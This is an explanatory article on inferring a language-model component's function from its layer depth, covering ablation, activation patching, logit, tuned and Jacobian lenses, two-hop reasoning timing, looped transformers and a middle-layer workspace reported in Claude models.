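# What the Layer Location of a Mechanism Reveals About Its Function in a Language Model

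## Layers, components and the inference from place to function

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next unit of text. The models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, which are neural networks built from a stack of layers that share the same design but have their own learned numbers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and Llama-3.3-70B has 80. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the insides of these networks, often describe a part by its depth, meaning its position between input and output. On a common account, early layers assemble words out of fragments and late layers refine the prediction. Concluding that a part refines the prediction because it sits in a late layer is an inference from place to function.

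*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes finding the right location as a standard first step before researchers edit a stored fact, steer a behaviour or train a detector on a model's internal state. A wrong inference about what a layer does can therefore misdirect all three.

### What happens inside a layer

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table, the embedding, turns each token into a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream at the token's position, and every layer then adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a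 communication channel that all the layers use to exchange information and that does no processing itself.

A layer makes two additions, one from its attention sublayer and one from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) sublayer. With h for the residual stream as it enters the layer:

h' = h + Attn(Norm(h))

h_next = h' + MLP(Norm(h'))

Norm rescales the vector to a standard size before the sublayer reads it. The sublayer's output goes back into the stream by plain addition.

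Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. An attention sublayer contains many heads, which run in parallel. At position i, a head gives a weight to every position up to and including i, with the weights adding up to one, and then sums transformed copies of the vectors at those positions:

head output at i = Σ (over j ≤ i) aᵢⱼ · W · Norm(hⱼ)

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight on position j and W is a learned matrix. The weights determine which positions the head takes information from, and W determines what information it takes. Because separate learned matrices control the two, heads with identical attention patterns can carry quite different information.

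The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents a common interpretation in which each neuron detects a pattern in the stream and adds a fixed vector to it, scaled by the neuron's activation.

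After the last layer, a final normalization and the unembedding matrix turn the stream at the last position into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Unrolled over all L layers, the vector that reaches this final step is a sum:

h_final = h₀ + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂ + … + Attn_L + MLP_L

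Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can remove or replace each term, which lets us speak of separate components. But the terms are not independent, since Attn₂₀ depends on everything before it and changing MLP₃ usually changes Attn₂₀ too. Each term also stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, so the output of a head in layer 20 can affect the logits directly, through any later layer, or both.

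These equations describe the "pre-norm" transformer. The original design normalized after the addition, but pre-norm is now more common in large models, according to the review *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026). Some newer models change the residual stream itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a model series from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a stream several times the usual width, which a learned matrix remixes between layers. In *ARLoop* (2026), later layers take a weighted combination of earlier outputs instead of the fixed sum. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several streams. Findings from the plain design may need retesting on these newer models.

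### Removing a component, or swapping its output

To ablate a component, researchers replace its output with one that carries no information about the current text, then measure what changes. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another, randomly chosen input.

Zeroing a component also does damage beyond removing its information. Later layers were trained on a stream that contains the component's usual output, and zero is often very different from that output. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that zeroing a component with no bearing on a task can still push later, relevant components outside the range of inputs they normally receive. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*,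 call the two kinds of harm deletion, which is the loss of information that later computation needed, and spoofing, which is the insertion of a value that makes the model treat the text as some other text or as something unlike anything in training.

Li and Janson also estimated the amount of spoofing by searching for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They used a task in which the small model GPT-2 must finish a sentence about two people with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. The best constant holds no more information about the sentence than zero does, so the extra damage from zero ablation must be spoofing. This result covers only one task in one small model, but it is enough to cast doubt on raw ablation scores.

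Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved copy. If this makes "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome", the activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Both prompts are in English and call for a place, so patching a component that deals only with those facts has no effect, because its output is the same on both prompts.

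The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Suppose the Colosseum prompt is the clean one, on which the model behaves as expected, and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one. Copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the answer, while copying from clean into corrupted tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results, using the example of a component that needs input from both A and B. Corrupting either input spoils the answer, but restoring A alone doesn't recover it, because B is still corrupted. If the component needs only one of the two inputs, restoring either recovers the answer, but corrupting just one doesn't spoil it.

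Both techniques need a measure of how much the output changed. One such measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Suppose the intact model gives "Rome" a logit of 15 and "Paris" 11, a difference of 4, and with one head ablated it gives 13 and 12, a difference of 1. The ablation has reduced the logit difference by 3. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, the odds of "Rome" over "Paris" have dropped from about 55 to 1 to less than 3 to 1.

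The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over tokens before the intervention, P, with the distribution after it, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln(P(t) / Q(t)), summed over every token t

If a model with a three-word vocabulary assigns probabilities of 0.8 to "Rome", 0.1 to "Paris" and 0.1 to "London", and an ablation changes these to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.8 · ln(1.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.25) + 0, or about 0.24. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed.

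The two measures can disagree. If the ablation had instead produced 0.4, 0.05 and 0.55, "Rome" would still be eight times as probable as "Paris", so the logit difference would be unchanged, but the KL divergence would be about 0.45. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference, partly because it also detects components that work against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most, but warn that a patch can improve it just by lowering the wrong answer's logit.

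### Four claims about one attention head

A researcher might suspect that an attention head in layer 20 of a 32-layer model carries a landmark's city to the end of the sentence, so that the model continues "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Four claims about this head might be true: it sits at layer 20, an observer can read the city from its output, the model's answer depends on it, and it computes the function the researcher suspects. People easily infer one claim from another, but each can be true when the next is false.

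We can tell from the architecture, without an experiment, that the head is at layer 20. But its location doesn't establish whether its output contains anything about the city. On this sentence, the head might put nearly all its attention weight on the word "The" and write almost nothing.

The usual evidence that a layer contains some information is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from saved activations. Another method is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding partway up the stack. Neither shows that any later layer uses the information. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) measured this gap in Llama-3.3-70B, using dialogues in which the model had to work out how expert its conversation partner was. A probe distinguished four levels of expertise best at layer 8, with an accuracy of 0.79 against 0.25 for guessing. They then patched in the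 difference between two levels of expertise and scored how far a probe at the last layer followed, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. The score was 0.01 when they patched layer 8 and 0.86 when they patched layer 36, although the partner's expertise was barely readable by layer 40.

The study covers one model and 28 synthetic conversations. The activations came from a single position, just before the model's next turn, and the dialogue text was unchanged, so heads above layer 8 may have collected information about the original partner's expertise again from the earlier turns. That could explain the null result at layer 8, although the most readable layer was still the wrong place to intervene.

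*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a cleaner case in tiny two-layer models that process nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth early on, but removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect, while blocking a single attention link made performance collapse. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects. Patching activations in the middle layers flipped the count, even though probes recovered little about the count from those activations.

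Now suppose that ablating the head lowers the answer's score by 3 logits. The answer does depend on the head, but the head may not be the part that carries the city. Some of the drop could be spoofing. The head might also delete old information from the stream, as Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do. Without such a head, the leftover information could garble the answer even though the head never handled the city. Patching has a similar problem. An activation restored in layer 20 already contains the results of the 19 layers below, so the patch can bring back the right answer even if the decisive work happened in layer 5.

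A claim that the head computes a particular function must also specify what the head takes in, what it does with that input and how later parts of the network use the result. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal account of when a simple, readable algorithm faithfully describes a network. Roughly, interventions on the network must have the effects that the algorithm predicts for the matching interventions. For this head, patching in its output from a sentence about the Louvre should change the answer to "Paris". Changing the language of the prompt should not change the city the head carries, and moving the landmark to another place in the sentence should move the head's attention with it.

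The effect should also be specific. Barez and colleagues measure specificity as a component's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. A head that has an effect of 3 logits on landmarks and 3 on each of three unrelated tasks scores 0.25, so it would be a mistake to call it a landmark head.

### A strong and a weak form of the inference

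This section examines the inference from a component's layer alone to its function. The strong form of the inference is that depth identifies function, so a researcher told only that a component sits at layer 20 of 32 could say what it computes. Taken literally, this is very hard to defend, because a single layer holds many heads and often thousands of neurons, which would all have to do the same job. The strong form is more plausible for whole layers, or for runs of neighbouring layers that work as a stage.

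In its weak form, depth only changes the odds of one function against another. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For two candidate functions F and G:

odds of F over G, given the depth = prior odds × P(depth | F) / P(depth | G)

Suppose a head either copies names into the answer or joins word fragments, and the two seem equally likely at first. If name-copying heads are six times as likely as fragment-joining heads to be in the last third of the network (an invented figure), then learning that this head is there makes the odds 6 to 1 that it copies names. Those odds help in deciding what to test first, but concluding that the head copies names would still be wrong one time in seven. The strong form of the inference from place to function requires the ratio to be enormous for every rival function.

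The weak form is difficult to apply because researchers need to estimate the ratio from a reasonable sample of components whose functions they have already established without relying on depth. A ratio that holds in one family of models may also not hold in another.

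## What the order of layers guarantees

Within a single pass through the model, a component's input is the embedding plus the outputs of earlier components, so we know without an experiment that it can't use anything computed later. If a head in layer 9 copies a name that another head found, the other head must be in layer 8 or lower. Ablating a head in layer 12 would not change anything in layer 9. Heads in the same layer can't use each other's outputs either, though in the standard design that layer's MLP can use the outputs of all its heads.

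The constraint also applies across positions. A head in layer 9 can take information from earlier words, but only from their vectors as they were after layer 8. If layer 30 computes something about an early word, it can't reach later words before layer 31.

Depth usually only makes a function more or less likely, but it can sometimes rule one out with certainty. A function that depends on a chain of k earlier steps, each using the result of the one before, needs at least k sublayers below it, so P(depth | F) is zero anywhere shallower. Depth alone can't identify a mechanism's function, because any function possible at layer 5 is also possible at layer 25, as long as the information it needs is still in the residual stream.

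### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Given the sequence A B … A, it makes B more likely as the next token. Elhage and colleagues found these heads in small transformers that have attention but no MLPs.

Say that A is at position 5, B at position 6 and the second A at position 20. At position 20, the head has to attend to position 6 and copy the token there. How strongly it attends depends on a score, which the head computes from the vectors at the two positions. In the first layer, the vector at position 6 contains the token B and perhaps its position, but nothing about its neighbours. If we replace the A at position 5 with another token, the score for position 6 stays the same. A first-layer head can learn that B often follows A, but can't detect that B followed A in this text.

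A previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies the missing information. At every position, it attends one position back and copies information about that token, so the vector at position 6 also records that the preceding token was A. A head in the next layer can then attend to positions whose preceding token matches the current one, so from position 20 it attends to position 6 and copies B. Elhage and colleagues saw induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. The heads worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which tokens usually follow which doesn't help.

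The ordering constraint doesn't determine what the earlier head does. In models that write position information into the residual stream, an induction head can also form in a second way. One head at position 20 finds the earlier A and copies its position, and a head in a later layer attends to the position right after that A. This also takes two attention layers, but neither head is a previous-token head. So a researcher who finds an induction head in layer 6 knows that some lower layer performs part of the computation, but not which layer or which part.

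Behaviour that looks like induction is weaker evidence of an earlier step than the mechanism itself. The tokenizer that Elhage and colleagues used often kept a name like "Ralph" whole after a space and split it into "R" and "alph" elsewhere. Some heads in one-layer models attended from "R" back to the whole name and predicted "alph". This looks like induction, but it needs no earlier step because the token for the whole name contains both "R" and "alph".

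### Two-hop questions

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon, called the bridge entity, and then look up his spouse. If it does these two steps in order within one forward pass, the second has to happen in later layers than the first. A model could store Lennon's marriage in its early layers and complete "The spouse of John Lennon is" correctly, but still fail on the longer prompt because it identifies Lennon only after those layers.

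If a model stored each fact at a single random depth, two facts would be in the right order half the time, three facts one time in six, and four facts one time in 24. Real models may store a fact at several depths, which would make the right order more likely.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this timing in six Llama and Pythia models. From a set of 82,020 two-hop questions, they removed those that a model could answer with part of the question missing, and tested several hundred per model. They used Patchscopes to copy an internal vector into a separate prompt that asks for a description of an entity, then checked what the model wrote. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, the bridge entity (Lennon in the example) first appeared at the end of the first hop (the word "Imagine") at layer 7.7 on average. The answer first appeared at the last word of the question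 at layer 16.9. The order was the same in all six models on questions they answered correctly, although in the 80-layer LLaMA 3 70B the two layers were closer, at 27.1 and 30.7.

These averages leave out many cases, since Patchscopes found the bridge at the end of the first hop in only 46% to 75% of the correctly answered questions. In three of the six models, the bridge became readable at the last word after the answer did, on average. The order in which entities become readable is therefore only a rough guide to the order in which a model computes them.

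Biran and colleagues also tested the idea that failures come from a late first hop. They copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and ran the model from there. This "back-patching" corrected 32% to 66% of the questions that a model had failed despite giving both facts correctly when asked separately. But they counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. The timing evidence is mixed, because the bridge appeared later on failed questions in four models and slightly earlier in the other two.

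A controlled experiment provides stronger evidence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts were used in two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact was one of these. Otherwise, its accuracy stayed near chance, even though it could recall the second fact on its own.

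Their explanation is that the upper layers never have to learn to look up the fact. When the model recalls a single fact, the lower layers have already found the answer by about layer 5, and the upper layers pass it on with an almost linear transformation. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, supplied as internal vectors instead of tokens and without any two-hop examples. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially. In this small model at least, the failures occurred because the lower layers could look up the facts and the upper layers could not.

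The layer at which information becomes available also matters in ordinary pretrained models. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, gave models a second-hop question containing a description such as "the country of citizenship of" some person. At the end of the description, Shi replaced the internal vector with the model's own vector for the country, taken from a neutral sentence. Replacing it in early-to-middle layers (2 to 10 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B) raised accuracy from at most 0.06 to between 0.20 and 0.26, while replacing it in late layers failed. When the question named the country outright, accuracy was 0.22 to 0.34.

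However, the second hop is spread over many layers, so it would be misleading to say it happens at any one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, blocking all attention to the bridge preserved at least 90% of the correct answers only if it began at layer 24 or later.

Some two-hop failures have a different cause. After fine-tuning on a person's new citizenship, models could state the new country but often failed questions that depended on it. Shi found that fine-tuning had not moved the vector at the bridge closer to the new country. Replacing that vector with the right one raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 0.21–0.28 to about 0.55, so the later layers could do the second lookup once they had a usable input. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) had already found that models failed to combine two facts learned in fine-tuning but could succeed when one of the facts came from pretraining.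 A failed two-hop question is therefore weak evidence that a fact is stored too early.

On longer questions, the final answer can become readable at an earlier layer than a bridge entity. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer was first readable at layer 4.2 on average (at the last word), and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6 (at the subject). They saw no such inversion on two-hop questions.

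This doesn't break the ordering constraint, which applies to what a component uses, not to what Patchscopes can read. The bridge may have been present earlier in a form the method missed, or the early answer may have been a guess from the wording. A question that asks for a continent has few possible answers. Liu and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, in which early layers bring up many candidates and later attention selects among them. Corrupting early activations at the last few tokens did more damage than corrupting them at the subject in the weaker GPT-J, but much less in Llama 3 8B. This suggests that GPT-J relied more on such guesses.

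### How many steps lie behind a component

A head's depth sets an upper limit on the number of sequential steps that lead to its output, but the true number may be far lower. A head in layer 20 has 19 layers below it, or 38 sublayers, so its output could be the end of a chain of 39 steps. It could also be the first step, if the head responds only to the embedding.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, counted the possible routes in image-recognition networks, which also add each block's output to a running sum. At each block, a path either goes through the block or skips it. With L blocks there are 2^L paths, and C(L,k) of them go through exactly k blocks. For 24 blocks:

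total number of paths = C(24,0) + C(24,1) + … + C(24,24) = 2^24 = 16,777,216

mean path length = 24 / 2 = 12

Only one of these paths goes through all 24 blocks, while about 94% go through 8 to 16 of them. If each layer counts as one block, 2^19 = 524,288 paths lead into a head in layer 20, and one of them comes straight from the embedding.

Veit and colleagues found that almost all of the gradient, the training signal, in a 54-block image network came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks. These made up only 0.45% of all paths, so counting paths doesn't show which ones matter. This result is about how image networks learn, and it may not apply to what a trained language model computes. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found no evidence that language models use more layers for questions that need more reasoning steps, which gives some reason to suspect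 that they leave depth unused as well.

It is also tempting to treat each path as a separate contribution to the output, which is wrong when the blocks are nonlinear. For two blocks f₁ and f₂ and an input y₀, the output is:

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

The last term splits into f₂(y₀) + f₂(f₁(y₀)) only if f₂ is linear. For example, suppose f₂ is a single neuron that outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1.5, and y₀ and f₁(y₀) are both 1. Their sum is 2, so the neuron outputs 0.5. Either input alone produces zero, so the 0.5 can't be attributed to any single path.

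In attention-only models, Elhage and colleagues get a separate term for each path by recording the attention patterns, holding them fixed and ignoring normalization. But the length of a path can still understate the number of steps. In an induction head, the embedding of the copied token B passes through one head on its way to the logits, so the path has length one. The previous-token head affects only where the induction head attends, and fixing the attention patterns hides that dependence.

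### Where place and step come apart

The ordering constraint applies only within a single pass. Once a model writes a token, the next pass feeds that token into the first layer, so a step in layer 5 can depend on an earlier step in layer 30. A model that writes "John Lennon" before it answers can look up his spouse in its early layers. Each token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits, but a model can write thousands of them. According to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most capability gains since GPT-4 have come from written-out reasoning rather than from more reasoning within a pass.

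Layer numbers also mean different things in different designs. In some models, attention and MLP run side by side:

h_next = h + Attn(Norm(h)) + MLP(Norm(h))

GPT-J and the Pythia models run attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP can't use the attention output of its own layer, and each layer allows one sequential step instead of two. Biran and colleagues found that the answers to two-hop questions first appeared at layer 14.1 on average in Pythia 6.9B and at layer 16.2 in LLaMA 2 7B. Both models have 32 layers, but the LLaMA model could have taken more than twice as many sequential steps by that point.

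Depth-recurrent models, also called looped transformers, further weaken the link between a layer's position and its function by running the same layers several times in one pass. Zhang and colleagues built one by sharing weights between the top four layers of their model and the bottom four. It learned to answer all the kinds of two-hop question they tested, including those the ordinary version had failed on. A layer that looks up the first fact in one round can look up the second fact in the next, so we can't assign the layer to only one of the lookups. The ordering constraint still applies to the sequence of steps, but we need both the layer and the round to locate a step.

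*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) applied the logit lens to a model with four layers in its loop. In the examples from the first round, the first three layers gave mostly spaces and formatting marks, and the fourth gave unrelated words such as "colleges". By the eighth round, digits were common in the first three layers, but the fourth still gave mostly unrelated words. In these examples, the lens output depended on the position within the loop as well as on the number of steps so far. The fourth layer may hold its information in a form that the unembedding can't translate.

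Looping may already matter in leading models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, although Raschka treated the details of its architecture as rumour in a September 2026 article. In an informal test that month, Subramani gave Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning. For one question, the models had to work out which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the national capital farthest down the Danube, Astra was right 70% of the time and Sol was never right.

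Subramani suspects that looping gives Astra repeated access to facts stored in early layers, which would fit the results from the eight-layer model. But Astra and Sol probably differ in many other ways, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to recurrence.

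## Reading predictions and concepts from intermediate layers

The order of layers limits what a component can use, but it doesn't show what the residual stream contains at a given layer. To find that out, researchers use readouts, which turn the stream at that layer into words. Two readouts applied to the same vectors can place a word's first appearance many layers apart. If "Rome" first appears at layer 20, researchers therefore need to consider how the readout works before concluding that layer 20 computed the answer.

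### Three lenses

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, is the simplest readout. At the end of the network, the stream holds what it held after layer ℓ plus everything the later layers added. With W_U for the unembedding matrix:

logits = W_U · Norm(h_ℓ + later updates)

The logit lens sets the later updates to zero:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = W_U · Norm(h_ℓ)

Applying the unembedding to the hidden state at layer ℓ gives a score for every token, as if the model stopped at that layer. This method assumes that layer ℓ already stores a word in the form that the unembedding decodes.

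Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this assumption often fails. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. They also averaged the lens's probabilities over a large sample of text and compared them with the final layer's averages. If the lens showed an early guess that later layers revise as they process more evidence, the two averages would match. But in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between them was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The final predictions of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

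The tuned lens adds a translation step for each layer:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = W_U · Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ can rotate and stretch the vector, and b_ℓ stands in for what the later layers add on average. Belrose and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained A_ℓ and b_ℓ to make the lens's output match the model's final prediction as closely as possible, which greatly reduced the bias. A translation trained for one layer usually also worked on neighbouring layers, but it worked less well where the stream's statistics differed more between layers. This suggests that the stream's format mostly changes gradually with depth.

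The training target is also a weakness, because the translation can use any pattern in h_ℓ that tends to accompany the final answer, even if the model hasn't computed that answer yet. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) reports that when a prompt requires an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip that step and show the output.

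Their own method, the Jacobian lens, measures cause and effect instead of correlation. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry records how much one number in the final vector changes when a researcher slightly nudges one number in the layer-ℓ vector. Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

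Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = W_U · Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

The average includes effects on later positions, so the top words are those that the vector tends to make the model output at the current position or a later one. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

The Jacobian lens assumes that the effect of a whole vector is a scaled-up version of the effect of a tiny change, and that the average effect over many contexts applies to a single prompt. It can only label concepts with single tokens, so the concept of a prompt injection, for example, shows up as the separate words "prompt" and "injection".

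### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, the first number is the answer's logit, and normalization does nothing. After layer 3 the stream is (0, 2). The 2 represents the answer, but in a coordinate that the unembedding ignores. A later block then adds M·h to the stream, where

M = [[0, 1], [0, −1]]

M · (0, 2) = (2, −2)

The stream becomes (2, 0). Overall, the block has multiplied the stream by I + M = [[1, 1], [0, 0]].

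The logit lens gives the answer a score of 0 at layer 3 and a score of 2 after the block. The block only moves the answer from the second coordinate to the first, but a researcher who sees the score rise might conclude that the block computed the answer. The Jacobian from layer 3 to the output is I + M, and (I + M) · (0, 2) = (2, 0), so the Jacobian lens already gives the answer a score of 2 at layer 3. With enough varied training text, a tuned lens would learn a translation that gives the same score.

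The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens give different results if the later block does not use the second coordinate and an attention head copies the answer from an earlier word instead. If the second coordinate happens to be 2 whenever the copied answer is 2, the tuned lens still decodes the answer at layer 3. But changing the second coordinate slightly has no effect on the answer's logit, so the Jacobian lens correctly gives 0.

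The Jacobian lens can mislead as well. Suppose the block moves the answer on one prompt in four and does nothing on the others. The average Jacobian is then I + M/4, which turns (0, 2) into (0.5, 1.5). The lens scores the answer 0.5 on every such prompt, although the final logit is 2 on some and 0 on the rest. The lens measures a vector's average effect across contexts, which may differ from its effect on a particular prompt.

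### The depth at which something appears

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) designed the units of a 12-layer transformer to act like on-off detectors that people could name. Given "It was the best of times, it was the", the model continues with "worst". The raw logit lens shows words related to this answer only at layers 9 to 11. A tuned lens shows a unit in layer 3 already promoting "worst" and a unit in layer 5 promoting "opposite". The tuned lens therefore makes the mechanism visible six layers earlier, a difference of half the network's depth.

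Some of that difference may come from how the positions were chosen. The raw readings all come from the last position in the prompt, while each tuned reading comes from whichever of ten positions looked most relevant, which makes an early hit more likely. At layer 3, "worst" was also the last of the five words shown, after "confusion", "highlight", "main" and "frustration". Because a tuned lens learns from final outputs, an early "worst" could also reflect a correlation the lens picked up in training. The example comes from one small model and one training run, so the figure of six layers may not carry over to other models.

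Two measures of the same vectors can peak at different layers. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared the vectors at a word such as "bank" in a sentence about money and a sentence about a river, using three models from GPT-2 small to the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B. The angle between the two vectors was largest in the middle layers and partly shrank again in the late ones, but the KL divergence between their logit lens predictions was largest in the final layers. Swapping late-layer vectors between sentences still changed the output, so those vectors still encoded the distinction between the senses despite the smaller angle.

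A researcher looking for the layers that distinguish the senses could therefore pick the middle or the end of the network, depending on the measure. Some of the sentences also make the result harder to interpret. In "The bank of the river was muddy", "river" comes after "bank", so the vector at "bank" can't reflect it. The distance measured for such sentences must come from other differences, such as the earlier words and the position of "bank" in the sentence.

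### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution applies the logic of the logit lens to one component at a time. The final stream is a sum of component outputs, so a token's logit splits into one share per component:

share of component c in the logit of token t = (w_t · c) / s

Here c is the vector the component added at the last position, w_t is the token's unembedding vector, and s is the factor by which the final normalization rescales the stream on this prompt. To find which components favour "Rome" over "Paris", researchers replace w_t with the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. This method is a popular first step in a search because it scores every head and MLP from a single run of the model.

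The score measures only a component's direct effect on the output, so it can badly understate how much the answer depends on that component. In the two-dimensional example, a component in layer 3 wrote (0, 2) and gets a share of 0, while the later block wrote (2, −2) and gets a share of 2. But ablating the layer-3 component lowers the answer's logit from 2 to 0.

The error in the attribution tends to grow with a component's distance from the output. The MLP in the last layer affects the output only directly, so the attribution captures its whole effect. A head in layer 5 of 32 can also act through 27 later layers, which may translate its output, amplify it or erase it. Later components can also compensate when researchers ablate an earlier one, which makes it harder to check the attribution this way.

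If researchers rank components by their shares and study only the top ten, they will tend to pick late components, even when earlier ones were decisive. They might then report that the important heads for a task are in the last third of the network, a finding that would be partly a result of the search method.

Oskin's model suggests that a search of this kind could miss a lot. Oskin decoded the outputs of single units with the raw unembedding, which shows their direct effect on the logits. The decoded words made sense in layers near the start and end of the network but looked like noise in the middle. Yet in each MLP from layer 3 to layer 8, at least 82% of the detectors responded decisively to some inputs and not to others.

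Applying J_ℓ to the component's output before the unembedding includes the average indirect effects and gives the layer-3 component in the example a share of 2. The later block still has a share of 2, so the shares add up to 4, while the logit is 2. The later block's contribution comes entirely from what the earlier component supplied, so it belongs in both shares. Shares that include indirect effects therefore generally don't add up to the output.

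### A workspace in the middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to map Claude Sonnet 4.5 by relative depth, in work published by Anthropic in July 2026. In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts were mostly noise. Between about 38% and 92% of the depth, they often named concepts relevant to the task, including some that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. In the last few layers, they named the next token instead. In one test, the model had to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top readout was "orange" at a range of middle layers and "edly", the rest of the word, in the last layers.

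They call the middle band a workspace, after a theory in neuroscience in which many brain processes share a small pool of information (neuroscientists have since commented on the comparison). Four statistics put its boundaries at similar depths:

- The lens's top tokens rarely included the model's actual next token in the early layers, and did so much more often in the last few.
- A few tokens began to stand out clearly from the rest about a third of the way up.
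- The same top word tended to persist across neighbouring positions only in the middle band.
- The directions that the lens assigns to tokens were squeezed into a small part of the available space in early layers, and spread out sharply where the band begins.

All four statistics come from the lens, so its errors affect them all. If a vector in layer 5 pushes the output one way on half of all prompts and the opposite way on the other half, the slopes cancel and the lens shows nothing, even though the vector affects the output on every prompt. This is more likely in early layers, because more nonlinear steps lie between them and the output. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether the first third of the model lacks readable content or the lens fails to detect it.

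They also ran a test without the lens. They completed sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the vector moved smoothly from one country towards the other as the blend changed. From about 38% of the depth onward, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This is good evidence that the processing changes near that depth, but it doesn't establish what the layers above it do.

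Interventions give more direct evidence about function. At each layer, the Jacobian lens associates every token with a direction in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of each of two such directions a vector contained, swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the vector unchanged. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, swaps like this produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

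Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. This would be surprising if the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer and swapping it changed the output directly, without affecting any intermediate step.

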